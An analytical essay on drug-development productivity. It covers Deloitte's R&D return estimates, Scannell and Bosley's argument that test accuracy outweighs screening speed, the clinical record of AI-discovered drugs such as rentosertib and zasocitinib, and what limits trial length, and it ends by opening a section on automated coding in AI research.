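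The FDA may also have helped. Pammolli and colleagues note that the share of requests it granted for "breakthrough therapy" status, which speeds up development and review, rose from 33% in 2013–2015 to 44% in 2016–2018. This would be a rare case of regulation loosening rather than tightening. However, companies may simply have become better at choosing which drugs to submit.

A later review, *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), casts doubt on whether the turnaround will last. Drawing on the finances of the 200 largest drug companies and on more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023, it finds that efficiency has stabilised but too many drugs still fail late in development. It estimates that a new drug costs more than $3.5 billion.

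Companies have also been developing many more drugs for each one approved. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that Citeline counted 5,995 drugs in development worldwide in 2001 and 23,875 in 2025. The count quadrupled, while US approvals roughly doubled. The comparison is loose because drugs now in development will take years to reach the market, if they ever do, and companies never seek US approval for some of them. Still, it suggests that much of the rise in approvals came from trying more drugs rather than choosing them better.

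The count then fell 3.9%, to 22,940 at the start of 2026. A change in how Citeline collects its data probably inflated the 2025 figure, and the company thinks the true number has been fairly flat for several years. The number of drugs entering development also fell by 1.3% in 2025.

### Returns and costs in 2025

The best-known measure of current performance is an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte of what large drug companies earn on their research. It uses the internal rate of return, which is the interest rate at which the money a company puts in would have to grow to match the money it gets back. At a return of 7%, $1 billion spent today brings back nearly $2 billion in ten years, compared with $1.33 billion at 2.9%.

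Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* gives most of the history below. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* also gives the latest figure, and the 2024 figure can be worked out from that report.

| Year | Estimated return | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% | Profits from blockbuster drugs |
| 2019 | 1.5% | Rising costs and lower sales forecasts |
| 2021 | 6.8% | COVID-19 vaccines and treatments |
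| 2022 | 1.2% | COVID-19 products leave the late-stage group |
| 2024 | 5.9% | Obesity and diabetes drugs |
| 2025 | 7.0% | Obesity and diabetes drugs |

The 2025 recovery depends on GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity. Without them, the return would have been 2.9%, down from 3.8% a year earlier. The median company's return barely moved, from 3.8% to 4.0%. Obesity drugs made up 1% of the forecast value of late-stage drugs in 2022 and about 25% in 2025.

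These figures are projections by Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice to the industry it measures. They cover only drugs in or near the last stage of testing and rely on analysts' forecasts of future sales. The projected return can therefore jump because analysts expect a drug to sell more, without any change in how research is done. The 2022 drop was also partly an artefact, because the COVID-19 products left the calculation when regulators approved them.

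The long fall before 2020 may also be partly an artefact of how the companies were chosen. Scannell points out that analysts tend to study companies that have recently done well, which then drift back towards the average. Deloitte began with 12 large companies and later expanded to the 20 with the biggest research budgets in 2020. Some of the original group had presumably become large through luck that was unlikely to continue.

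Costs depend less on sales forecasts, and they are still rising. Deloitte put the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch, including failures, at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion in 2024 and $1.19 billion in 2010. Most of the companies raised their spending in 2025, while the number of late-stage drugs fell by 4.6%. Since Deloitte divides spending by late-stage drugs at large companies, its estimate can rise even while approvals per dollar stay flat across the industry.

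Deloitte's retrospective says that every edition of the series named some technology, from genomics to AI, as the possible answer to low productivity. Each took longer than the optimists had expected to produce a measurable gain. The author now thinks the critical question for AI is whether it can reduce Phase III failures, which the retrospective calls the biggest single cause of rising costs.

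## Why accurate tests can matter more than fast ones

To reduce late failures, a drug company has to choose better candidates using the tests it can run before trials. A faster test lets the company choose from more candidates, while a more accurate one helps it choose better from those it has. In 2016, Scannell and Bosley compared the two with a mathematical model and found that small differences in accuracy, which many people in drug research would dismiss as noise, can outweigh enormous differences in speed.

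### A score and a true value

Every candidate in the model has a score on an early test, such as how strongly it blocks an enzyme, and a true value, which is how well it would do in the final test. For a drug, the final test is usually regulatory approval. The company sees only the score. It sets a threshold, sends the candidates above it to the next stage and drops the rest.

The correlation between the two numbers, written ρ, measures the test's predictive validity, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

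The threshold also represents speed, because faster testing allows a stricter threshold. A company with room for one candidate at the next stage can take the best of 100 if it can test 100, or the best of 1,000 if it can test 1,000.

Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of the selected candidates would be good when one candidate in 100 was good and when only one in 100,000 was. Over much of the range they studied, raising ρ by 0.1 improved that share more than testing ten times as many candidates. In some cases, a change of 0.1 could offset a hundredfold change in the number tested. The same reasoning applies to any cheap test used in place of an expensive one, including a benchmark for AI models.

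### The arithmetic of a better test

A simpler calculation than theirs shows where this result comes from. Suppose scores and true values both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations above the average. (About 16% of candidates are more than one standard deviation above average, and 2.3% are more than two.) If the company selects a fraction P of the candidates, then

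mean true value of those selected = ρ × φ(t)/P

Here t is the threshold and φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t. The factor φ(t)/P is the mean score of the selected candidates. Their mean true value is ρ times that score, so the two are equal only when the test is perfect (ρ = 1).

If the company selects one candidate in 100, t is 2.33, φ(t) is 0.0267 and the mean score of the selected candidates is 2.67. At ρ = 0.5, their mean true value is 1.33 standard deviations above the pool's. The last three columns of the table below give the mean true value for other cases.

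| Tested per candidate selected | Mean score | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.67 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.37 | 1.35 | 1.68 | 2.02 |
| 10,000 | 3.96 | 1.58 | 1.98 | 2.38 |
| 100,000 | 4.48 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 2.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.95 | 1.98 | 2.47 | 2.97 |

Testing 1,000 candidates at ρ = 0.4 gives 1.35, and so does testing 10,000 at ρ = 0.34. Both are hardly better than testing 100 at ρ = 0.5. Speed helps even less in bigger screens. A company that tests 10,000 candidates at ρ = 0.5 does as well as one that tests a million at ρ = 0.4.

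This happens because very high scores are rare. The first tenfold increase in testing raises the mean score by 0.70, but the last raises it by only 0.47. Increasing ρ, by contrast, multiplies the whole mean score. Testing 100 candidates at ρ = 0.2 gives 0.53, which is more than the 0.49 from testing a million at ρ = 0.1.

The numbers rise down every column, so faster testing does harm in this calculation only if the company gives up accuracy to get it. A fall in ρ from 0.5 to 0.27 would cancel the gain from a ten-thousandfold increase in testing.

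One accurate test can work better than several mediocre ones. Scannell and Bosley worked through a case in which the top tenth of candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth on its own score. One test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for every good one it finds. Two tests need 33 if all the correlations are 0.7, and three need 70 if they are all 0.6. Adding a second test can even make the selection worse if its scores correlate closely with the first test's but poorly with results in patients. Drug researchers can easily miss this, because they usually judge a test by whether the candidates it passes also pass the next test.

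*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) estimates the financial value of accuracy by treating all the work before human trials as one large test. It finds that a small improvement in that test's predictive validity (ρ) could be worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate entering Phase I.

### Good models that use themselves up

Scannell and Bosley offer the model as a partial explanation of Eroom's law. They suggest that the best disease models, the animals or cells that stand in for a human illness, fall out of use because they succeed. Companies use them to find good drugs, and once the patents expire, cheap generics leave little reason to look for more. Poor models stay in use for decades because the disease remains uncured and nobody has anything better.

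Suppose the models for five diseases have ρ values of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, an average of 0.5. Once companies have good drugs for the first two diseases, the average for the other three is 0.4. That drop is large enough to cancel a hundredfold increase in testing, from 10,000 to a million, even though no model has become worse.

Scannell and colleagues use cancer as an example of a poor model that stayed in use, whereas a good model for stomach acid became redundant. The US National Cancer Institute routinely screened compounds on two mouse leukaemias from 1955 and on 60 human cell lines from 1985. Cells like these grow quickly, and screening on them identified drugs that could cure some fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias. Some blood cancers double in size within four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more, and the drugs did little for most patients with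 advanced disease. The test was accurate for a small group of cancers, but companies relied on it for many others.

This explanation is partly circular, a flaw Scannell also criticised in talk of "low-hanging fruit". If people call a model good because it led to a drug, good models will always seem to have led to drugs. High success rates for later acid-reducing drugs don't settle the question either, since copying a mechanism that already works in patients is easier than finding a new one. A fair test would have experts rate old models without knowing how the drugs turned out. Scannell and colleagues propose a similar test, in which researchers design a rating method on one set of historical projects and then try it on another.

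There is better evidence that a new experimental model can make a line of research possible. Companies could not usefully run high-throughput screens for drugs that act directly on the hepatitis C virus until researchers got its genetic material to copy itself reliably in cultured cells.

### Why companies buy speed instead

A manager can count the compounds a robot tests in a week, but can at best make an educated guess at ρ, how accurately a model predicts a drug's effects in patients. It takes years for enough drugs to reach patients to show whether a model is accurate, and by then there is less reason to improve it. Companies can also patent a new molecule more easily than they can own a better testing method, so much of the benefit of a better model may go to their rivals.

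In *The predictive validity crisis*, a Drug Target Review article, Scannell and Singh (2025) call poor models "false positive-generating devices" and argue that running them faster produces failures faster. They accuse some early AI drug companies of doing this by choosing models that were better suited to machine learning than to representing human disease. The argument holds if a company uses the extra speed to start more trials, because it will pay for more failures. A company that starts the same number of trials but sets a stricter threshold for candidates should get slightly better ones.

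### Testing the assumptions

Real scores and true values may not follow a bell curve. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions, and the results were often similar but sometimes different. The shape of the distribution matters most at the extremes. Suppose a few candidates are so much better than the rest that each tenfold increase in testing doubles the mean true value of those selected. Testing ten times as many candidates would then increase that value far more than raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5, which adds only 25%. But errors can also be extreme. If the highest scores come mainly from compounds that interfere with the assay, a larger screen will mostly find more of those compounds.

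A harder problem is that very few people know ρ. To measure it properly, a company would have to give patients a representative sample of candidates, including those that scored badly. Instead, it tries only the high scorers, and among these the correlation looks much weaker. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a test with a ρ of 0.5 would show a correlation of only 0.18 among the top 1% of scorers, so a useful test could look almost worthless. Chip researchers can measure ρ more easily because they can complete a layout that scored badly and see how it turns out.

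There are also too few drugs to measure small differences in accuracy between tests. If researchers tried two tests on separate sets of compounds with known results in patients, they would need about 1,000 compounds per set for an 80% chance of telling a ρ of 0.5 from one of 0.4. Scannell and Bosley estimate that there are only about 1,000 approved drug molecules.

Researchers can measure narrower kinds of accuracy, and the results are discouraging. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* compares side effects in animals and patients for 108 cancer drugs. A type of toxicity seen in animals also appeared in patients 65% of the time, by the median estimate, while one not seen in animals was absent in patients only 50% of the time. These drugs had all reached human trials, so the figures leave out compounds that animal tests stopped. *Integration of microphysiological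 systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a recent review, reports that animal tests and patients agree on liver injury in only about 50–60% of cases. *Assessing Scientific Soundness and Translational Value of Animal Studies on DPP4 Inhibitors* compares the effects of a class of diabetes drugs in animals and people. It recommends more such studies but describes access to the data as a bottleneck.

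When there are no direct measurements, Scannell and colleagues want experts to estimate ρ and give a range, such as 0.7 with a 90% range of 0.4 to 0.8. For a company that selects one candidate in 10,000, that range of ρ gives mean true values from 1.58 to 3.17. The difference is about as large as the effect of a ten-thousandfold change in testing at ρ = 0.7. The model is therefore a strong reason to find out how accurate a test is, but it can't be used to establish that falling accuracy caused the industry's decline.

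Some drugs also fail for reasons that no laboratory test could predict, such as a change in company strategy. Filipova and colleagues estimated that biology caused about 77% of failures overall. If that share held in the 2010s, a test that removed every biological failure would have raised the success rate from about 9% to about 31%, and one approval would have needed about three candidates instead of 11.

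### AstraZeneca's reform

The drug company AstraZeneca provides the closest thing to a field test. In the late 2000s it brought more compounds into late-stage development than the industry average, but a larger share of them failed, according to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018). In 2014 the company published a review of its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. Scannell and Bosley note that the review found that managing research by the quantity of activity had sometimes been counterproductive.

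AstraZeneca had already revised its strategy in 2011, requiring teams to judge whether they had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Managers also tried to encourage "truth seeking", which meant looking for a project's faults instead of just trying to move it forward.

The company reported in 2018 that its success rate, from the choice of a candidate drug to the end of Phase III, had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Few candidates could complete all these stages within five years, so the later figure must largely combine results from different projects at different stages. If the success rate at each of the four stages, from animal testing to Phase III, rose about 1.5-fold, that would be enough to produce the overall increase.

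Some of the gain probably had other causes. AstraZeneca's results in the first period were worse than the industry average, so they might well have improved without any reform. According to Pammolli and colleagues, failure rates elsewhere also fell somewhat in the early 2010s. AstraZeneca employees and shareholders published the figures. BioCentury adds that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drugs, and that new biology would be a better test.

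The reform also changed several things at once, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from more accurate tests. A company can raise its success rate by working on diseases for which accurate tests already exist. A second article in Drug Target Review praises Vertex and Regeneron for choosing diseases with exceptionally strong genetic evidence. Choosing diseases this way is sensible for a company, but it does little for patients whose disease still lacks a good model.

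### How many candidates to test

Economists have reached a related result from a different starting point. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), in *Superhuman Science*, model an innovator who uses AI to rank a vast number of possible inventions, then pays to test the most promising. Each test is expensive but always gives the right answer. If G of the N possibilities would succeed, the chance of success for the one ranked r is

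p(r) = 1 / (1 + ((N − G)/G) × e^(β(r − G − 1)))

The parameter β measures the accuracy of the ranking, much as ρ does for an early test. When β is 0, every possibility has the same chance of success, G/N. As β grows, the successes move toward the top of the list. If every success is worth having, the innovator should keep testing down the list until the chance of success is too low to justify the cost of a test.

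Suppose 100 of a million compounds would succeed, and each test costs 5% of what a success is worth. With no ranking, each compound has a one in 10,000 chance of success, so no test is worth paying for. If β is 0.1, the top 38 compounds are worth testing, and about 11 should succeed. If β is 0.2, the top 69 are worth testing, and about 54 should succeed. In this case, more accurate prediction increases the demand for testing.

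The demand for testing can also fall when a company needs only one success. If each compound has a 10% chance of working, the company has to test 29 at once to be 95% sure of finding at least one that works. If better prediction raises the chance to 50%, five are enough.

Agrawal and colleagues also find that better prediction yields less when later stages are expensive or inaccurate. In the example with 100 good compounds, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds net value equal to about 41 successes. If each test costs ten times as much, which is half the value of a success, the same improvement adds only about 23.

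An AI system can learn to rank candidates accurately from past successes and failures, but companies have little incentive to publish failed experiments, which limits what it can learn. Diseases without effective drugs also provide few successes to learn from, so predictions may be least accurate where patients most need a new treatment.

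## Drugs discovered with AI and the wait for clinical trials, 2020–2026

Since 2020, drug companies have been running human trials of compounds that machine learning helped them choose or design. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that sells AI services to the industry, reports that none had won US approval by October 2026. One candidate is waiting for the regulator's decision, though people dispute whether it counts as an AI discovery. Another has just entered Phase III.

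### What the software does

An AI-discovered drug is one whose target or molecule a company chose or designed largely with machine learning, but usage is inconsistent. The best-known count, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers, Bruens and colleagues, 2024), also includes vaccines and existing drugs that software matched to a new disease.

A program typically chooses a target by comparing which genes are active in diseased and healthy tissue, adding published findings about each gene, and ranking the genes by how likely they are to drive the disease. A generative program then proposes molecules that might fit the target. Other programs score each molecule for how tightly it should bind and how easily a chemist could make it, and the generator proposes more like the best ones. Further models, trained on data from older compounds, predict whether the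 molecule will dissolve, how fast the liver will break it down and whether it is likely to be poisonous. Chemists make the most promising molecules, test them and feed the results back into the programs. Medicinal chemists have always done this kind of directed search, but now most of the rounds are done on a computer.

Roland, of the IQVIA Institute, reports that AI programmes at small drug companies most often used the technology to design a molecule, usually against a target that biologists already knew. Fewer programmes used it to find the target, and only a handful did both.

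### Claims about time saved

The strongest claims come from the companies that sell the technology. Insilico Medicine says in *AI Meets IPF* that it takes an average of 13 months from the start of a project to find a compound ready for final animal safety tests, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. It also says it makes only 60 to 200 molecules per project, where chemists may otherwise make thousands. The British company Exscientia claimed to have designed its first clinical compound in under 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years.

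These comparisons use different baselines, and no one seems to have given the same target to two similar teams, one with the software and one without. Some of the cost claims are harder to believe. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* repeats an estimate that Insilico spent about $150,000 over 18 months to find a target and a drug candidate, but warns that these figures come from the industry itself. That sum would barely pay one chemist for 18 months, so it presumably leaves out most staff costs.

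Even if the time savings are real, the years spent on trials and review limit the overall speedup. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, with five for discovery and animal tests and seven for trials and review. If AI cuts the five years to two, the total falls to nine, a speedup of 12/9, or about 1.33. Cutting the five years to zero would give 12/7, or about 1.71. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. If that figure replaces the seven years, cutting the first stage from five years to two gives a speedup of only about 1.29.

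Cutting trials and review from seven years to four would also give a speedup of 1.33, and would probably be worth more to the company. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file soon after they find the compound. Saving years in trials, unlike saving years before filing, therefore gives the company longer to sell the drug without competition.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the clearest case of an AI-discovered drug, because Insilico used software both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that kills half of patients within three or four years. Insilico's program ranked an enzyme called TNIK as the best target. Researchers had studied TNIK in cancer but had not linked it to IPF. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going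 from target discovery to drug candidate took about 18 months, and that 78 healthy volunteers then took part in a Phase I trial.

The Phase IIa trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, enrolled 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals. Seventeen took a placebo, and 18 took the drug on each of three dosing schedules. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest single daily dose could forcibly exhale an average of 98.4 ml more air than at the start, while those on placebo could exhale an average of 20.3 ml less.

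This is encouraging but weak evidence that the drug works. The 95% ranges for the two averages are wide: 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these ranges gives a difference of 119 ml, with a range of about −10 to 250 ml, which includes zero. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the 98.4 ml a significant improvement over placebo, but it is a change from the patients' starting point. One placebo patient's two pre-treatment readings differed by more than 600 ml, and an error that large in one of 17 patients would shift the group's average by 35 ml.

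Insilico describes serious side effects as rare in all groups, but AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports serious adverse events in seven of the 18 patients on the highest single dose and three of the 17 on placebo. That difference could be due to chance. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

A larger trial is needed to settle both questions. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in Phase III took the drug on 9 September 2026. The trial should enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, treat them for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. Its lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions", so in 2029 or 2030.

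Insilico announced the compound in early 2021, so the project must have begun around 2019, and the whole process will take 10 or 11 years if everything goes well. That is about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as the average of more than 13 years cited by Filipova and colleagues. The last patient finished Phase IIa in August 2024, and the first dose in Phase III came 25 months later. That gap was longer than the 18 months Insilico had spent finding both the target and the molecule.

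### Zasocitinib and the dispute over the label

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger began work on it around 2016 using free energy perturbation, a physics-based method, according to IntuitionLabs. But press coverage typically credits AI with the design, as in BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

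In this method, a program simulates the movement of atoms while it gradually turns one molecule into a slightly different one. It does this once with the molecule attached to the protein and once in water. The difference between the two results predicts how much more tightly the new version will bind. At body temperature, an advantage of 1.4 kilocalories per mole means tenfold tighter binding. The calculation doesn't require a model trained on examples, so zasocitinib doesn't count as discovered with AI under a definition based on machine learning, unless such models had a larger role than described here.

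Software did not discover zasocitinib's target, an enzyme called TYK2 that passes on inflammatory signals. Bristol Myers Squibb won approval for its own TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, in 2022. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* reports that the Japanese company Takeda bought zasocitinib the same year for $4 billion upfront.

Takeda ran two main Phase III trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients, against a placebo and an older pill called apremilast. After 16 weeks the results were:

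| Outcome | Zasocitinib | Placebo | Apremilast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin, smaller trial | 71% | 11% | 32% |
| Clear or almost clear skin, larger trial | 69% | 13% | 30% |
| Completely clear skin, smaller trial | 33% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Completely clear skin, larger trial | 25% | 1% | 4% |

In a separate trial, with results released in June 2026, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu. US regulators have since accepted Takeda's application for priority review and plan to decide in the first quarter of 2027, about 11 years after the work began.

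Zasocitinib looks like a success for computational design, whether or not it is called an AI drug. It is also a follower drug, a kind that target-based screening already produced well. Rentosertib's Phase III trial is a harder test, because nobody had shown that blocking TNIK helps patients with scarred lungs.

### Candidates that companies dropped

Exscientia's DSP-1181, which the company claimed to have designed in under a year, entered human trials in January 2020. The company's Japanese partner dropped it after Phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that the drug's safety profile was favourable, and says that such decisions often depend on competition and business strategy as well as on the molecule.

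MedCity News (2023) reported more setbacks, with disappointing trials in atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), schizophrenia and cancer. The eczema drug came from BenevolentAI, a London company whose software had picked the target. Patients tolerated the cream, but it relieved their itching and inflammation no better than a placebo. The company then cut about half its jobs.

Ulotaront's developers found the schizophrenia drug by using machine learning to classify the behaviour of mice, without first choosing a drug target. It failed in two Phase III trials, in which patients on placebo improved about as much as those on the drug. Under a broad definition of "AI-discovered", an AI-discovered drug had therefore failed in Phase III three years before rentosertib began that phase.

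Recursion photographs cells and uses software to look for compounds that make diseased cells resemble healthy ones. It chose REC-994, an existing compound, to test against a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. An early Phase II result looked promising, but longer follow-up did not confirm it, and IntuitionLabs lists REC-994 among three programmes that Recursion ended in May 2025. Rentosertib's 12-week result could also fade over 52 weeks.

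Recursion set out to find 100 clinical candidates in ten years. About ten years later, it had four, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. Recursion absorbed Exscientia in 2024. *AI in Drug Discovery* (Khairil, Koay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the market values of all three companies fell after early clinical results disappointed investors.

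A list of failures proves little by itself, because most drug programmes fail. At the average rates in Chancellor's data, 14 of every 15 programmes that enter Phase I never reach the market. Determining whether AI has changed those odds requires counting successes and failures together.

### Success rates in Phase I and Phase II

Jayatunga and colleagues went through the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, most of which were still in trials. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the numbers behind their success rates. The 95% ranges below follow from those numbers.

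| Phase | Successes | Rate | 95% range | Industry comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 68–97% | 40–65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 29–40% |

The Phase I result is probably not luck. If the true success rate were 65%, the top of the industry range, 21 or more successes out of 24 would occur only about once in 75 tries. But ten Phase II trials are too few to show much. If the true rate for AI-discovered drugs were 28%, Chancellor's figure for Phase II, four or more successes out of ten would occur about 30% of the time. Jayatunga and colleagues compared the 40% success rate with a historical average of about the same size and saw no improvement. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook compared it with a current average of 29% and saw an improvement.

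Companies' choice of projects could explain part of the Phase I advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. A fair comparison would use conventional drugs aimed at equally well-understood targets.

Roland's newer count comes somewhat closer to this, since it compares small companies that used AI with other small companies. In the latest three-year window, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase I, a much larger share than in the other group. The shares that passed Phase II were about the same. There were too few Phase III results to analyse. Roland argues that if AI had only pushed weak candidates through Phase I, more of them would have failed in Phase II. That is a good argument, although a small sample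 could hide a modest drop in the Phase II pass rate.

If 75% of programmes passed Phase I instead of Chancellor's 47.3%, and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. Each approval would need about nine entrants to Phase I instead of 15. But it would still need seven entrants to Phase II, because a higher Phase I pass rate doesn't make the drugs that pass more likely to work. Assuming ordinary Phase III results, Boston Consulting Group concludes that the net effect is positive but modest, according to ProMarket.

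### Why a safer molecule need not work better

Phase I mainly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* uses this difference to explain the phases' different success rates. Machine learning appears good at designing molecules with good drug-like properties, but it has not yet made it much clearer which targets matter in a disease.

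This is unsurprising given the available data. Chemists have measured solubility, binding and toxicity for huge numbers of compounds, so a model has plenty of examples to learn from, but it has far fewer examples of targets tested properly in patients.

Suppose a drug works only if the molecule safely reaches its target (probability m) and blocking that target helps patients (probability t). The chance of success is m × t. With m = 0.8 and t = 0.3, it is 24%. Perfect chemistry would raise m to 1 and the chance of success to 30%, a 1.25-fold gain. Raising t from 0.3 to 0.5 while m stays at 0.8 would raise it to 40%, a 1.67-fold gain. BenevolentAI's eczema cream, which was safe but ineffective, is an example of a high m with a wrong target.

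### Why Phase II failures cost so much

The cost model that Paul and colleagues published in 2010 shows how much the cost of developing a drug depends on its target. They assumed that a company spends $15 million on each candidate in Phase I, $40 million in Phase II and $150 million in Phase III. Phase III costs the most per candidate, but two-thirds of the candidates that enter Phase II fail there, and by then the company has also paid for their discovery, animal tests and Phase I trials.

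Their figures imply spending of about $870 million per approval, excluding the cost of capital. The table shows how much of that a company would save if no drug failed at a given stage and everything else stayed the same.

| Stage | Share that passes in the model | Saving if all passed |
|---|---|---|
| Animal testing | 69% | 10% |
| Phase I | 54% | 22% |
| Phase II | 34% | 45% |
| Phase III | 70% | 28% |

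Making all discovery work before animal testing free would save 25%, a little over half as much as eliminating Phase II failures. Raising the Phase I success rate to the 87.5% that Jayatunga and colleagues found would save about 18%. These savings overlap, so they can't be added together. Including the cost of capital would increase the value of cheaper discovery, because companies pay for discovery first. Even so, free discovery would not reduce Phase II failures, the largest source of waste.

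### What sets the length of a trial

The time a trial takes is roughly

set-up + patients / (centres × monthly recruits per centre) + treatment and follow-up + analysis

Rentosertib's Phase IIa trial recruited 71 patients at 22 centres in nine months, or 0.36 patients per centre per month. Treatment took 12 weeks, but the whole trial, including follow-up, took 14 months. If the 47 Phase III centres recruit at the same rate, they will enrol 17 patients a month and take 19 months to reach 320. The last patient will then take the drug for a year. Nobody could therefore analyse the full results or apply for approval until 31 months after recruitment starts, which fits the lead investigator's estimate of three to four years.

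Doubling the number of centres would save nine or ten months at most, because patients would still need 52 weeks of treatment. Patients with this disease lose lung capacity slowly, and in a shorter trial the loss would be hard to distinguish from measurement error. Testing whether the drug prevents deaths would take longer still. Companies can test psoriasis drugs faster, because doctors can see within 16 weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared.

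Regulators want to know about side effects that are rare or slow to appear. Takeda's application includes data from nearly 3,000 patients, and a further study follows some of them for up to three more years. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, the chance of missing it in 3,000 patients is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. With 300 patients, the chance is 74%. Software might warn a company about some of these side effects, but regulators still expect the company to look for them in people.

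### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines show how fast trials can go when governments and companies treat speed as worth almost any price. Moderna, which had chosen its vaccine's sequence within days in January 2020, gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March, began a Phase III trial of about 30,000 people on 27 July and received US authorisation on 18 December. The design took about 1% of those 11 months, so a faster way to design vaccines would have made almost no difference. (Design was quick partly because earlier research on related coronaviruses had already identified the target.)

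A company normally waits for Phase II results before it pays for Phase III, because its preparations would be wasted if the drug failed. For the Covid-19 vaccines, the US government funded much of the testing and ordered doses in advance, so companies could prepare large trials and start manufacturing while the early trials were still running.

The rest of the speed came from the pandemic. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill to show a difference between the groups. If a trial needs 150 cases among 15,000 people on placebo, and 0.6% of them fall ill each month, it reaches that number in less than two months. At a tenth of that rate, it would take nearly 17 months. Regulators also authorised the vaccines after a median of about two months of follow-up, because many people would die during each month of delay.

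Only some of this would help with other drugs. A sponsor with enough money could overlap the phases of any programme, and could have removed much of the two-year gap between rentosertib's trials. But more money would not make patients' lungs decline sooner, and a trial has to wait for that decline to measure whether the drug slows it.

### Attempts to speed up trials

AI may be able to shorten trials by reducing the number of patients they need. In one method, a company trains a model on patients from earlier trials to predict how each new patient would do on a placebo. Statisticians then adjust the results for these predictions, which removes some of the random variation between patients. If r is the correlation between the predictions and what actually happens, then

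patients needed = (1 − r²) × usual number

With r = 0.5, rentosertib's Phase III trial would need 240 patients instead of 320, and at 17 recruits a month it would finish nearly five months sooner. European regulators accepted a version of this method for certain trials in 2022. The method needs good records from many earlier patients, so it is least useful for rare diseases, where recruitment is hardest.

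Regulators are also trying to speed up their own work. In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a voucher scheme meant to cut the final review of selected drugs from 10 to 12 months to one or two months. Saving ten months would make a 12-year process about 7% faster. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on AI that companies use to support claims about safety or effectiveness, but according to IntuitionLabs, it doesn't cover AI used only for early discovery. Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer, according to Roland.

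None of this has yet shortened average drug development times. In 2025 they matched the longest of the past decade, according to Roland.

A company can also save time by simplifying a trial. Endpoints News reported that Recursion dropped the placebo group from one Phase II study and cut its planned enrolment to 37 people, which a spokesperson said would help it reach Phase III faster. Without a placebo group, though, it is hard to tell a drug's effect from chance or from the natural course of the disease. In rentosertib's Phase IIa trial, the range for the 17 patients on placebo extended to a gain of 76 ml, which is most of the improvement in the best treatment group.

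## AI research with automated coding, 2023–2026

AI researchers do nearly all of their work on computers, so they don't have to wait for patients to enrol or for a disease to progress. At Anthropic, a leading laboratory, AI programs now write most of the code. In November 2026 an outside evaluator estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That is a large gain for a whole research process, though much smaller than the gain in writing code, and nobody has cleanly measured how much of the speedup in model improvement was caused by automation.

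### From a question to a new model

Researchers begin a project by choosing a question, such as whether a change to the training data improves a model's mathematics. They design an experiment, write the code and run it on specialised chips, often with a small model because large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. Then they judge whether the change helped. The best changes go into a much larger training run, which produces the next model. Unlike a finished drug, that model can help with the next round of research.

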